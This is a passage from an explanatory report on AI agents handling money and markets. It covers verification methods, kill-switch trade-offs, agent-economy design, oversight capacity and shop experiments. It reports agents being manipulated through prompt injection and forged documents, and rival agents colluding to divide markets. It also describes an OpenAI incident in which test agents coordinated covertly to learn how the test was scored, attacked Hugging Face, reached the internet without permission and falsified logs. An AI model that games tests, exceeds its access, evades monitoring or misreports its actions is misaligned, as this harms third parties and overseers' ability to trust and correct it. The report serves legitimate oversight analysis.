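2. For a fixed period, anyone can run the same model on the same input.
3. A challenger who gets a different output also posts a bond. The two sides compare their intermediate results, halving the disputed part of the calculation each time, until they disagree about a single step.
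4. A smart contract carries out that step, and the side that got it wrong loses its bond.

The contract never has to run the model. A calculation of a trillion steps needs only about 40 halvings, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion. But both sides must round numbers in exactly the same way, or two honest runs could give different results.

This method takes about as much computation as running the model, so it can handle larger models than zero-knowledge proofs can. Xia and colleagues cite a demonstration with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a standard PC without a graphics processor. The main drawback is the wait for the dispute period to end. An agent that pays before then may learn too late that the result was false, but waiting rules out quick purchases.

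An unchallenged result is reliable only if at least one honest person was able and willing to check it. If a rerun costs $1 and a successful challenge earns $500, checking is profitable only when more than one result in 500 is false. If operators are more honest than that, checkers lose money and may stop, which makes cheating safe. A system can prevent this by paying checkers a regular fee or by planting false results for them to find.

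Developers can combine the methods. For example, a TEE could return a result at once, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm it later. The later check would expose a false result but wouldn't bring back money already spent. Shen and colleagues expect ERC-8004's validation registry to provide a shared public record of such proofs, though developers have withdrawn it for now. Xia and colleagues conclude that none of the methods yet gives strong enough guarantees for large language models that act alone when much is at stake.

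### When the proof is valid and the decision is bad

Even a perfect proof shows only that a program ran as specified, not that the decision was sound, that anyone had authorised it, or that nobody had manipulated the input.

Freysa's contest illustrates this. The winner got the model to treat paying out as consistent with its instructions. A TEE could have attested that the published program received the winner's message and approved the payment, and a zero-knowledge proof or an honest rerun would have confirmed the same output. None of these checks would have flagged the payment, because the approval was the model's actual output.

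In the contest this did no harm, because the rules promised the money to whoever succeeded. People could read the winning message to see how the trick worked, and nobody needed correction or redress. If someone used the same trick on an agent that managed a DAO's savings, people could dispute whether it was theft, as they did over The DAO in 2016.

The manipulation can also happen long before the payment. Spore.fun is an experiment in which agents issue tokens and breed new agents. A developer told Hu and colleagues that attackers there flooded one agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent recorded the token as its own. Attestation could have shown that the posts came from X, but not that they were true.

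Proofs are more useful when people can state a rule exactly. A smart contract can check that a payment is under $1,000 and goes to an approved address, but not whether the payment is a good idea. A DAO that wants protection against bad decisions therefore needs limits on what the agent can do, as well as proof of what it did.

### Tamper resistance and the power to stop

The operator of an ordinary agent can switch it off if it is faulty. Hu and colleagues argue that a kill switch defeats the purpose of a self-custodying agent because it returns control to a person. But without one, the security that protects the agent from thieves also prevents anyone from repairing it.

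The dilemma is real, but Hu and colleagues overstate it when they describe these agents as impossible to shut down. A TEE protects a program's secrets and code, but it can't stop someone from turning off the machine. Several interviewees said that most current agents would fail if they lost their data feeds or access to outside software. An agent is harder to stop if it runs an open model on many computers and pays for them itself. Even after an agent has been stopped, one developer pointed out, it is very difficult to prove that nobody will restart it.

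Cutting off an agent's supplies is also a poor way to correct it. It leaves the decision to cloud companies and AI developers, who owe the agent's users no explanation. If the wallet's only key is inside the TEE, stopping the agent for good can also lock up the money forever, so the people it harmed can't recover anything from the wallet.

Hu and colleagues are also too quick to treat every kill switch as a return to central control. Like an emergency council with only a veto, someone who can only freeze an agent cannot steal its money. They could still freeze a trading agent just before it sells a falling asset, or demand a bribe not to, but a DAO can limit this risk by dividing the power among several people.

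Developers have proposed several compromises, which place the remaining power in different hands.

| Compromise | What it does | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed upgrades | New code takes effect only after a waiting period | Whoever can approve new code, though users can withdraw first if the contract lets them |
| Shared keys | A payment or upgrade needs several signatures | Any group large enough to sign, or large enough to refuse |
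| Expiring authority | The agent's permission ends unless someone renews it | Whoever can renew it |
| Spending caps | The wallet refuses payments above a total for each day or week | The agent below the cap, and whoever can change the cap |
| Outside approval | Auditors must approve sensitive actions | The auditors, and whoever decides which actions are sensitive |
| Automatic shutdown | The agent stops when a stated condition occurs | Anyone who can bring about or prevent the condition |

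With shared keys, the number of signatures a payment needs affects both who can take the money and whether it can be recovered. Suppose an agent and two guardians have one key each, and any two keys are enough to make a payment. The guardians can rescue the money if the agent fails, but they can also take it without the agent's consent. If a payment needs all three keys, no two holders can take the money, but losing one key freezes it. In either case, a guardian who approves whatever the agent suggests adds little protection.

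Spending caps are the simplest protection, and they work even when nobody has noticed a problem. According to Noda's *The Lobstar Wilde Incident*, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent tokens worth $441,000 in 2026 to a stranger who had asked for $310. A cap of $1,000 a day would have prevented nearly all of that loss. The cap has to apply to total spending, because an agent could otherwise lose the same amount in hundreds of small payments. Xia and colleagues generalise this requirement, arguing that an agent must not be able to reach a forbidden result by combining permitted transactions.

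A spending cap also makes a delay in upgrades less dangerous. Suppose an agent can spend $2,000 a day, its users take three days to notice that someone has manipulated it, and new code needs another seven days to take effect. The users can lose at most $20,000 over those ten days, or $6,000 if a committee can freeze payments as soon as somebody notices. Without a cap, the agent could lose everything on the first day.

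Authority that expires is the best protection against neglect, because the agent stops if everyone forgets about it, unlike Event Horizon's voting agents. But a private key can't expire, so the money has to stay in a smart-contract wallet that gives the agent temporary permission to spend, and somebody has to be able to recover the money after the permission ends. Expiry can also cause losses if the permission runs out while the agent has a loan to repay.

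*TRUST* (2026) proposes letting agents do routine work freely but requiring approval from a network of auditors for sensitive operations. The auditors could catch a strange payment that is still under the cap. Like the second machine in the retailer's payment example, they would have to check without relying on whatever deceived the agent.

On Spore.fun, the server automatically stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. No one has to be appointed to make the decision, but a token's price is a bad test of conduct. An agent could defraud people while its token rises, and a rival with enough money could push down the price of a harmless agent's token.

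For an agent that manages other people's money, a reasonable set of controls would be a low daily cap, permission that expires every month, a delay before upgrades take effect, and a committee that can freeze the agent but not spend its funds. The agent would no longer be sovereign, but its makers still couldn't empty the wallet. Attestation would become more useful, because it could show users that the program contained only the published controls.

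## Designing agent markets in advance: Google DeepMind's "Virtual Agent Economies"

Spending caps, expiry dates and freezes limit the damage one agent can do with one wallet. They don't settle who gets what when millions of agents compete for the same things, or stop many agents from failing together. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written by seven Google DeepMind researchers, proposes ways to address both problems but doesn't report results from a working system.

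### Origins and permeability

"Virtual Agent Economies" uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. People may design such an economy on purpose, or it may emerge as more of them use agents. Sandbox economies also differ in permeability, which is how much the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. A laboratory test in which agents trade with play money is designed and almost impermeable. The x402 payments described earlier grew without an overall plan and are highly permeable, because agents pay in a dollar stablecoin that the recipient can spend elsewhere.

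A market needs some permeability, because a completely sealed one would be no use to anyone outside it. But a very permeable market can spread a crisis. Tomašev and colleagues compare the danger to the flash crash of 2010, when automated traders apparently set off a sudden collapse in US share prices. They expect personal assistants to bargain with one another at similar speeds, too fast for people to intervene.

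One remedy "Virtual Agent Economies" considers is a separate currency for agents, which people could exchange for ordinary money only under supervision. If the exchange paid out no more than $1 million a day, for example, a crash among the agents could drain only that much each day, which would give people time to investigate. The limit would reduce financial losses more than disruption. If the currency collapsed, a hospital whose agent used it to buy supplies would still be unable to order anything.

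The agent economy's permeability depends on how everyone connects their agents, so no single company can decide it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a vast and highly permeable economy to emerge by accident unless people coordinate beforehand. Judging by the small amount of genuine trade on x402, that economy has been slow to arrive, which gives designers time to write rules but few real examples to learn from.

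### An auction with equal budgets

Without such rules, an agent market would probably favour people who can afford the best agents. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. They borrow a remedy from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors dividing an island's resources by bidding with equal numbers of clamshells. Everyone would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or a place at the front of a queue.

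Under Dworkin's envy test, a result is fair if nobody would rather have another person's purchases and leftover money than their own.

As an invented example, a university gives Ann and Ben 100 credits each. It auctions one night on its fastest computer and one licence for a medical dataset, and unspent credits remain valid in later auctions. Each agent knows the most that its user would pay:

| Item | Ann's limit | Ben's limit |
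|---|---|---|
| Night on the computer | 70 | 40 |
| Dataset licence | 30 | 60 |

The price of each item rises until only one agent is still bidding. Ben's agent stops bidding on the computer at 40 credits, so Ann pays 40 and keeps 60. Ann's agent stops bidding on the dataset at 30, so Ben pays 30 and keeps 70.

Ann has 60 credits and a night of computing that she values at 70, for a total of 130. She values Ben's dataset at 30, so with his 70 credits his share would be worth 100 to her. Ben values his dataset at 60, so his own share is worth 130 to him. He values the night of computing at 40, so Ann's share would be worth 100 to him. Neither envies the other, and nobody at the university had to judge whose research mattered more.

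### Unequal agents, resale and control of the budget

Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding. Ann's agent might learn from earlier auctions that Ben's always bids up to its limit. It could then bid 59 for a dataset that Ann barely wants, so that Ben pays 59 instead of 30. That would leave him with 41 credits rather than 70 and make him a weaker rival in the next auction. The result would still narrowly satisfy an auditor who applied only the envy test, because Ben's own share would be worth 60 + 41 = 101 to him and Ann's would be worth 100.

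Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that better agents may bid more cleverly or get more value from what they buy. The university could remove the bidding advantage by giving everyone the same bidding program, but then everyone would share its faults.

The envy test also relies on agents representing their users' preferences accurately. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the test could use the agents' preferences instead of the users', but an agent that has misunderstood its user may then pass the test with purchases that the user would swap. The agents in the Stanford class often misjudged their owners, so this could be common.

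Resale is harder to deal with. If Ben sells Ann 50 credits for $20, she will have three times as many as he does, and the auction will again favour people with money. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to control the exchange of agent currencies for ordinary ones. They also discuss a proposal for community currencies that would forbid or tightly limit such exchange.

But they want agents to be able to pay one another for concessions. In one of their examples, two agents try to book the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for virtual currency. Ann and Ben could disguise a cash sale as such a payment, with the $20 changing hands outside the market. Ben could also keep his credits, win the computer and run Ann's work on it for a fee.

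A ban on resale would also have a drawback, since Ben may need $20 more than he needs a night of computing. The case for a ban is stronger when the credits buy influence, such as votes or a hearing for a complaint.

Somebody must also decide how many credits to issue, how often to renew them and what to auction. If a university auctioned time on only one of its ten computers, the auction could be fair even though the other nine were never shared. Tomašev and colleagues would ask for proof of personhood so that nobody could collect several budgets, and they recognise that people without agents would need some other arrangement. They leave open how much to give an agent that represents a family or a company.

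Equal budgets may not be fair even between individuals. A blind student may need extra computing to read the same material as everyone else. Dworkin added an insurance scheme to his auction to deal with disability, and an agent market would need something similar. Whoever makes these choices has more influence than any bidder, and users cannot question or replace them through the auction.

### Paying agents to pursue a shared goal

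Tomašev and colleagues would also use agent markets for public purposes, drawing on the economist Mariana Mazzucato's idea of a mission economy. Agents would earn currency by contributing to a goal that society has chosen, such as cutting pollution. They recommend starting with small trials, such as managing a campus's electricity, a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply.

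Several agents will often contribute to one result. If an agent completes a task with help from three others, the reward should pass back along the chain according to how useful each was. This kind of judgement is difficult, and Deep Funding's jurors often disagreed.

A mission also needs a measure of success, which agents can manipulate. Suppose the campus market pays a building one credit for every kilowatt-hour it uses below its daily average for the previous week. An agent could raise the building's use from 100 to 150 kilowatt-hours a day for a week, wasting 350 kilowatt-hours, and then earn 50 credits on the first day it returned to 100.

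Even without AI, mission-oriented policy has critics. They complain, according to Tomašev and colleagues, that governments impose missions from above, favour particular industries and overlook the harm that one mission can do to another. Tomašev and colleagues recommend rewarding outcomes rather than chosen solutions. This should reduce favouritism, but it doesn't help with choosing the goal. They assume that a suitable democratic process will choose it.

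### Credentials and layers of oversight

Agents that trade with strangers need some way to judge them. Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, digitally signed statements that others can check. A marketplace might sign a statement that a seller has completed 500 jobs. The seller keeps the statement and shows it to a buyer, who checks the signature and decides whether to trust the marketplace. Buyers would have little reason to trust a credential from an unknown issuer, so sellers would gain less from inventing customers than they do under ERC-8004's open ratings. But well-known issuers would have a lot of power over newcomers.

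An agent could also use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it can afford a purchase without revealing its whole budget. This would keep a seller from raising the price to whatever the buyer could pay.

Tomašev and colleagues propose three layers of supervision. AI overseers watch the market and flag suspicious transactions. An automated system examines the flagged cases and can freeze accounts or payments while it gathers evidence. Human experts decide only the most complex, novel or serious cases.

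How closely people could examine these cases depends on how many there are. In a market with 10 million transactions a day, overseers that flagged one in 1,000 would produce 10,000 cases. If the automated system referred 1 per cent of those to people, they would have 100 cases a day to decide. At two hours each, that would take 25 people working full time. If trade grew tenfold, the market would need 250 people, or the original 25 would have only 12 minutes for each case.

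People would also depend on AI systems to flag cases for review. Human experts would never see a fraud that those systems missed, so the experts should also check a random sample of unflagged transactions.

When several agents cause harm together, Tomašev and colleagues would hold the group liable as a single entity, much as the law treats a company. Victims would not have to work out which agent was at fault, but the group could compensate them only if somebody had put money into it.

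The technical proposals are much further developed than the institutional ones:

| Proposal | What is specified | What is only sketched |
|---|---|---|
| Agent currency | Its purpose, and the need to supervise exchange | Who issues it, and how much people may exchange |
| Equal-budget auction | Equal starting budgets and the envy test | The bidding rules, the size of budgets, and the treatment of groups |
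| Mission economy | Settings for small trials | Who chooses the goal, and how to measure and reward progress |
| Credentials | How to sign, store and check them | Which issuers deserve trust |
| Layered oversight | The job of each layer | When to pass a case on, how many people to employ, and how to appeal |

### When checking becomes the scarce resource

The 25 reviewers face a problem that Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect across the whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that as AI makes work cheaper to produce, people's capacity to check it becomes the scarce resource.

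Their model gives every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

*w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for a mistake to come to light, and *S* is the expert's experience. A faulty program may fail within seconds, whereas a bad investment can take years to go wrong. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often see a problem coming. But if wages rise faster than experience, checking becomes more expensive even as the experts improve.

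Firms automate a task when an agent is cheaper than a person, and they check the result when checking costs less than they are willing to spend. In an invented economy of 100 equally important tasks, agents might be cheaper for 60 tasks and checking might be affordable for 50, with 35 tasks meeting both conditions:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | 35 tasks that agents can do safely | 25 tasks that agents do unchecked |
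| **Expensive to automate** | 15 tasks that people do and others can check | 25 tasks that rely on people's unspoken knowledge |

The danger lies in the 25 tasks that agents do unchecked. Firms have a reason to automate them anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues measure the resources lost to work that looks useful but isn't what people wanted:

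loss = (1 − alignment) × unchecked share × amount of agents' work

Alignment here is a number from 0 to 1 for how well agents follow human intentions. In the example, 25 of the 60 automated tasks (about 42 per cent) go unchecked. If alignment is 0.9 and agents do 1,200 units of work, the loss is (1 − 0.9) × 25/60 × 1,200 = 50 units.

Catalini and colleagues would limit how much work agents do so that this loss stays below an agreed maximum. If the maximum were 50, agents in the example could do no more work until people checked a larger share of it or alignment improved. This sensibly ties growth to oversight, but nobody can observe alignment on unchecked work, so a market's operator would have to estimate it from random audits, which also need skilled people.

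Catalini and colleagues expect competent reviewers to become scarcer. Automating routine work removes the jobs in which beginners learn to recognise mistakes, and experts who correct agents produce records that developers can use to replace them. They point to falling employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, although it is too early to know whether this will lead to a shortage of reviewers. They suggest training people on realistic simulations instead.

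If one AI checks another and both have the same blind spots, more work will appear to be verified while more mistakes get through. Deep Funding took a similar risk when it based its opening prices and its suggestions to jurors on the same weights.

The shortage won't affect every task equally, because some answers are much easier to check than to produce. Catalini and colleagues give the example of mathematical proofs, which people can check without knowing how an AI found them.

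The equations also make the argument look more exact than it is, since Catalini and colleagues don't fit them to data. In issue 447 of his AI research newsletter, *Import AI*, Jack Clark called the paper fun but suspected that AI had written parts of it. He felt that the theory was there more for show than to support the argument. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge four chatbots' help with the manuscript. Their central point is still plausible without the equations, because the number of skilled reviewers can't grow as quickly as computing power.

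If they are right, judgement will often fail before explanation does. A market can easily record every trade, but someone with time and skill has to decide what the record means. Deep Funding, for instance, struggled to find enough jurors. Bonds also depend on checking, because they have to be larger when buyers catch fewer cheats.

Catalini and colleagues would make firms liable for their agents' mistakes, or require them to buy insurance, so that they spend more on checking. This should also help with redress, because an insurer has money to compensate victims and a reason to prevent claims. But Catalini and colleagues expect a few large firms to take over much of this business. Those firms could then decide which agents are safe enough to trade.

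### When institutions no longer need people

A market with enough reviewers could still stop serving people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. People influence governments and companies openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but governments also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, and companies need workers and customers. About 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labour. If AI systems did most of this work, institutions could neglect people and lose little, even if nobody broke a rule or tried to seize power.

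Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and can therefore give them less attention.

A town with an equal-budget agent market could develop in the same way. At first, most residents work and their taxes pay for the town's services. Twenty years later, taxes on AI companies pay for nearly everything. Residents still elect the council, receive equal credits and can appeal to a human reviewer. Then the council halves their credits to pay for a data centre. All five conditions of accountability might still formally hold, but a strike would barely reduce the council's revenue, and although voters can replace the council, the next one will depend on the same companies for money.

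This is the strongest objection to relying on market design, and it applies especially to equal budgets. People who live on credits can only ask the issuer to keep paying, because they have no necessary work that they can threaten to stop doing. The users of Event Horizon's pool were in a similar position, because the DAO had lent the votes and could take them back.

Tomašev and colleagues cite *Gradual Disempowerment* for the risk that people may feel disempowered if they leave too many choices to AI assistants. The more serious risk is that people actually lose power, and better auctions or credentials would not prevent that. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend a stronger social safety net, which would protect people's incomes, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that such redistribution can make citizens dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

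Oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them, although it still taxes its citizens heavily. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as the main force in history and describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He says they include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that could slow it, such as political movements or a change in public attitudes. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause major social conflict before it arrives.

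Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice and resist. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and warn that states could use AI to predict and suppress protest. Much therefore depends on whether people act while institutions still need them. Arbitrum's delegates did act when Event Horizon replaced human voters with agents, which gives Jedlička's view some support. But they succeeded because they still controlled most of the DAO's votes.

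Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions they make, to show whether people are losing influence. The operator of an agent market could publish similar figures and the share of its income that comes from the people it serves. If that share kept falling, users would have a reason to demand stronger rights while the operator still needed their money.

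## AI agents running shops and markets: what the experiments found

Rules for agent markets depend on how agents behave when they buy, sell and manage. Since 2025, researchers have tested this behaviour in simulated markets and a few real shops.

### Shopping among 300 businesses

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built with AI agents on both sides of each sale. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers choose among 300 invented businesses, which are either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer might want empanadas from a restaurant with free parking. The customer's agent searches a directory, questions the agents of the businesses it finds, and pays for one of their offers.

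A purchase is worth twice the items' average price if it includes everything the customer asked for, and nothing otherwise. If a meal costs $20 on average and an agent buys it for $18, the customer is $22 better off, or $18 worse off if they asked for parking and the restaurant has none.

When the agents received the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total for all customers. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. Even so, the leading models beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, regardless of parking or other amenities.

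Longer lists of search results led to worse purchases. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. People expect shopping agents to compare more options than they could themselves, but most models contacted only a few businesses however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its choices.

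The agents also accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, but it was sometimes smaller. GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor to reply 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5. A restaurant in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from charging less. The market's operator could remove this advantage by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together. Leading models showed little preference for the top search results, so they might compare a list of offers fairly too.

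Some businesses in the tests tried to manipulate customers' agents through their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about rivals or prompt injection. When the customer's agent was GPT-4o or one of two small open models, the injected instructions often sent every payment to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. The newest models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, date from 2025, so current agents may do better. But the test was fairly mild, because the text in a restaurant's description was fixed, and a real cheat can see what fails and try something else.

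### An AI shopkeeper and its AI manager

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, called Claudius, ordered stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Its instructions, which Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy.

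Claudius, an AI agent running a shop, lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the experiment's second phase, reports that employees had talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss and that it had once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and opened more machines in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. It is hard to tell how much the newer models contributed, because Anthropic changed other things at the same time. Claudius could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. Customers were also tiring of pressing it for discounts.

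Anthropic says one of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting either. Customers then paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

A supervising agent helped much less. Anthropic appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Some nights the two agents wrote to each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash set a sales target of $15,000, reported sales of $2,649.20 and miscalculated the difference by about $64.

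Anthropic suspects that the shop began to make money despite Cash, the AI agent that supervised the shopkeeper. Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper, so it had many of the same weaknesses. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise, was more useful because it had a separate job.

People were better supervisors. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so it had to ask a person before each purchase. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee work as a guard at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. It backed down when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire. These corrections worked because employees could read the agents' plans on Slack.

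When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, journalists there quickly manipulated the agent, according to Vending Times' *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). A forged document convinced the agents that the company's board had suspended Cash's powers, and everything became free.

This makes Sonnet 4.5's record in the simulated market look less reassuring. Anthropic doesn't say which version of Claude each trick worked on, and some may have worked on the older one. But people who could talk to the agent for weeks found weaknesses that a few prepared lines of text would not have exposed.

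### A store and a café with human staff

Andon Labs later opened larger businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and left the rest to an agent called Luna, according to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, which draws on Andon Labs' own blog post. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and interviewed job applicants by phone. It also ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026).

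*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for its café in Stockholm, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see.

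These mistakes show when people noticed a problem, not whether either business makes money. The baristas found out about the eggs after Mona had ordered them, whereas Claudius had to ask before it bought anything. Requiring staff approval for any unfamiliar product would probably have stopped the egg order without delaying the weekly milk order.

The store's website quotes Luna as "Owner", but Andon Labs holds the lease, so the landlord knows whom to pursue for unpaid rent. Andon Labs also built in protections for the people its agents employ, according to Fortune (2026). Attribution and redress are fairly secure here because a company chose to take responsibility for the agent, so the experiment can't show how workers and suppliers would fare if no company did.

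### How rivals can keep prices high without an agreement

An agent that gives away stock harms its owner, but agents that are good at making money can harm everyone else by learning not to compete with each other.

Economists often study this with a model called Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price. The more they produce between them, the lower the price. Suppose that two firms can each make two products, and that each product sells for

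price = 100 − (total output) / 2

In the figures used for an earlier experiment with AI agents, firm A can make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and firm B's costs are reversed. If each firm produces whatever earns it the most given the other's output, A makes about 47 units of the first product and B about 27. The price is about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 from the two products together. Neither can earn more by changing only its own output, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

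If each firm instead makes only the product it can make more cheaply, it will produce 60 units and sell them at $70 each. Each firm then earns $1,800, and customers get fewer units at a higher price.

Neither firm has to propose that they stay out of each other's markets. B could earn an extra $200 in one round by making 20 units of A's product. But A can see this in the published figures and enter B's market in return, which would put both back at about $1,444 a round, $356 less than before. One round of retaliation would cost B more than it gained, so a firm that looks ahead stays out. Competition authorities usually look for evidence of an agreement, and in this case there isn't one.

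### A prohibition and a penalty compared

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested what would stop AI agents from dividing markets in this way. They ran two-firm, two-product markets with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both in matching pairs and in mixed ones. The agents could keep notes and see past prices and quantities, but couldn't send each other messages. There were 90 runs under each of three sets of rules:

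- The agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- Their instructions also contained a written ban on collusion and market division.
- A program checked the published figures for signs of collusion and imposed penalties under rules that the agents knew in advance.

In the version with penalties, a firm first received a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and in the worst cases a suspension. Firms could earn back good standing. A permanent log recorded every decision with the evidence for it.

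The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by comparing it with the Nash equilibrium on two measures. One was how far each firm specialised in one product. The other was concentration, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. In the example above, the first product's concentration is 0.64² + 0.36², or about 0.54, when the firms compete, and 1 when A is the only seller. That is an increase of 86 per cent, and the researchers counted anything over 80 per cent as severe.

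| | No rules | Written ban | Automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The ban made little difference overall. With two GPT-5 Mini agents, the average grade rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Penalties lowered the grade for every pair of models.

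Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this with the same reasoning that sets the size of a seller's bond. The average penalty must at least match the gain from breaking the rules. In the example, colluding gains each firm $356 a round, so if the program catches collusion half the time, the penalty must be at least $711. The lowest fine, 35 per cent of $1,800, is too small at $630, but the next, at $1,350, is large enough.

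The penalties discouraged collusion but did not end it. The program imposed 427 fines, nearly five per run, which means many agents kept breaking the rules. The design does not pass the fines on to overcharged customers, so they get no redress.

The study's measure of success can also miss collusion. If each firm in the example cut its output of both products by a fifth, the price would rise from about $63 to $71 and both firms would earn more. Their market shares wouldn't change, so the study's grades would show no collusion. The program also checks for firms that change their output together, and might catch this. Profits fell by 16 per cent under the penalties, which suggests more competition, although the fines account for some of the fall. The prices customers paid would be a better test.

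### The Hugging Face incident

Unlike those rival agents, which had no way to communicate, a much larger group of agents communicated and worked together in July 2026, with no money at stake. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software faults and intended most of the agents to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

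The agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored so they could cheat on tasks many of them had found impossible. They organised themselves, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments and others passing on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. As the attack grew, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. A few refused, and some tried to stop the others from moving private data, but the attack went on.

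Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but when it disclosed the attack on 16 July it still didn't know which model was behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day, nine days after the intrusion began. It told the public on 21 July. The detailed record explained much of the attack, but only OpenAI, which had started the agents, identified the model responsible.

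It could have come sooner. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May one of its teams had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp this. They repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the board, and allowed the tests to resume.

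OpenAI also had software that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident.

OpenAI investigated with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Separately, Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment and received more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report, but they wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in cases they noted. They didn't examine how OpenAI responded or what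 it planned to change.

The researchers also found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts. The changes were small, but they mean an investigator can't rely on an agent's log unless a system the agent can't alter has recorded the same events.

OpenAI has since isolated its test systems more strictly and locked away the model mainly responsible. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible because staff don't have to prove there is danger before stopping the agents. It is less clear who pays for the damage. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police before it knew the source, and The Record, in *OpenAI models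 behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, expected the incident to raise questions about liability.

### From single experiments to large economies

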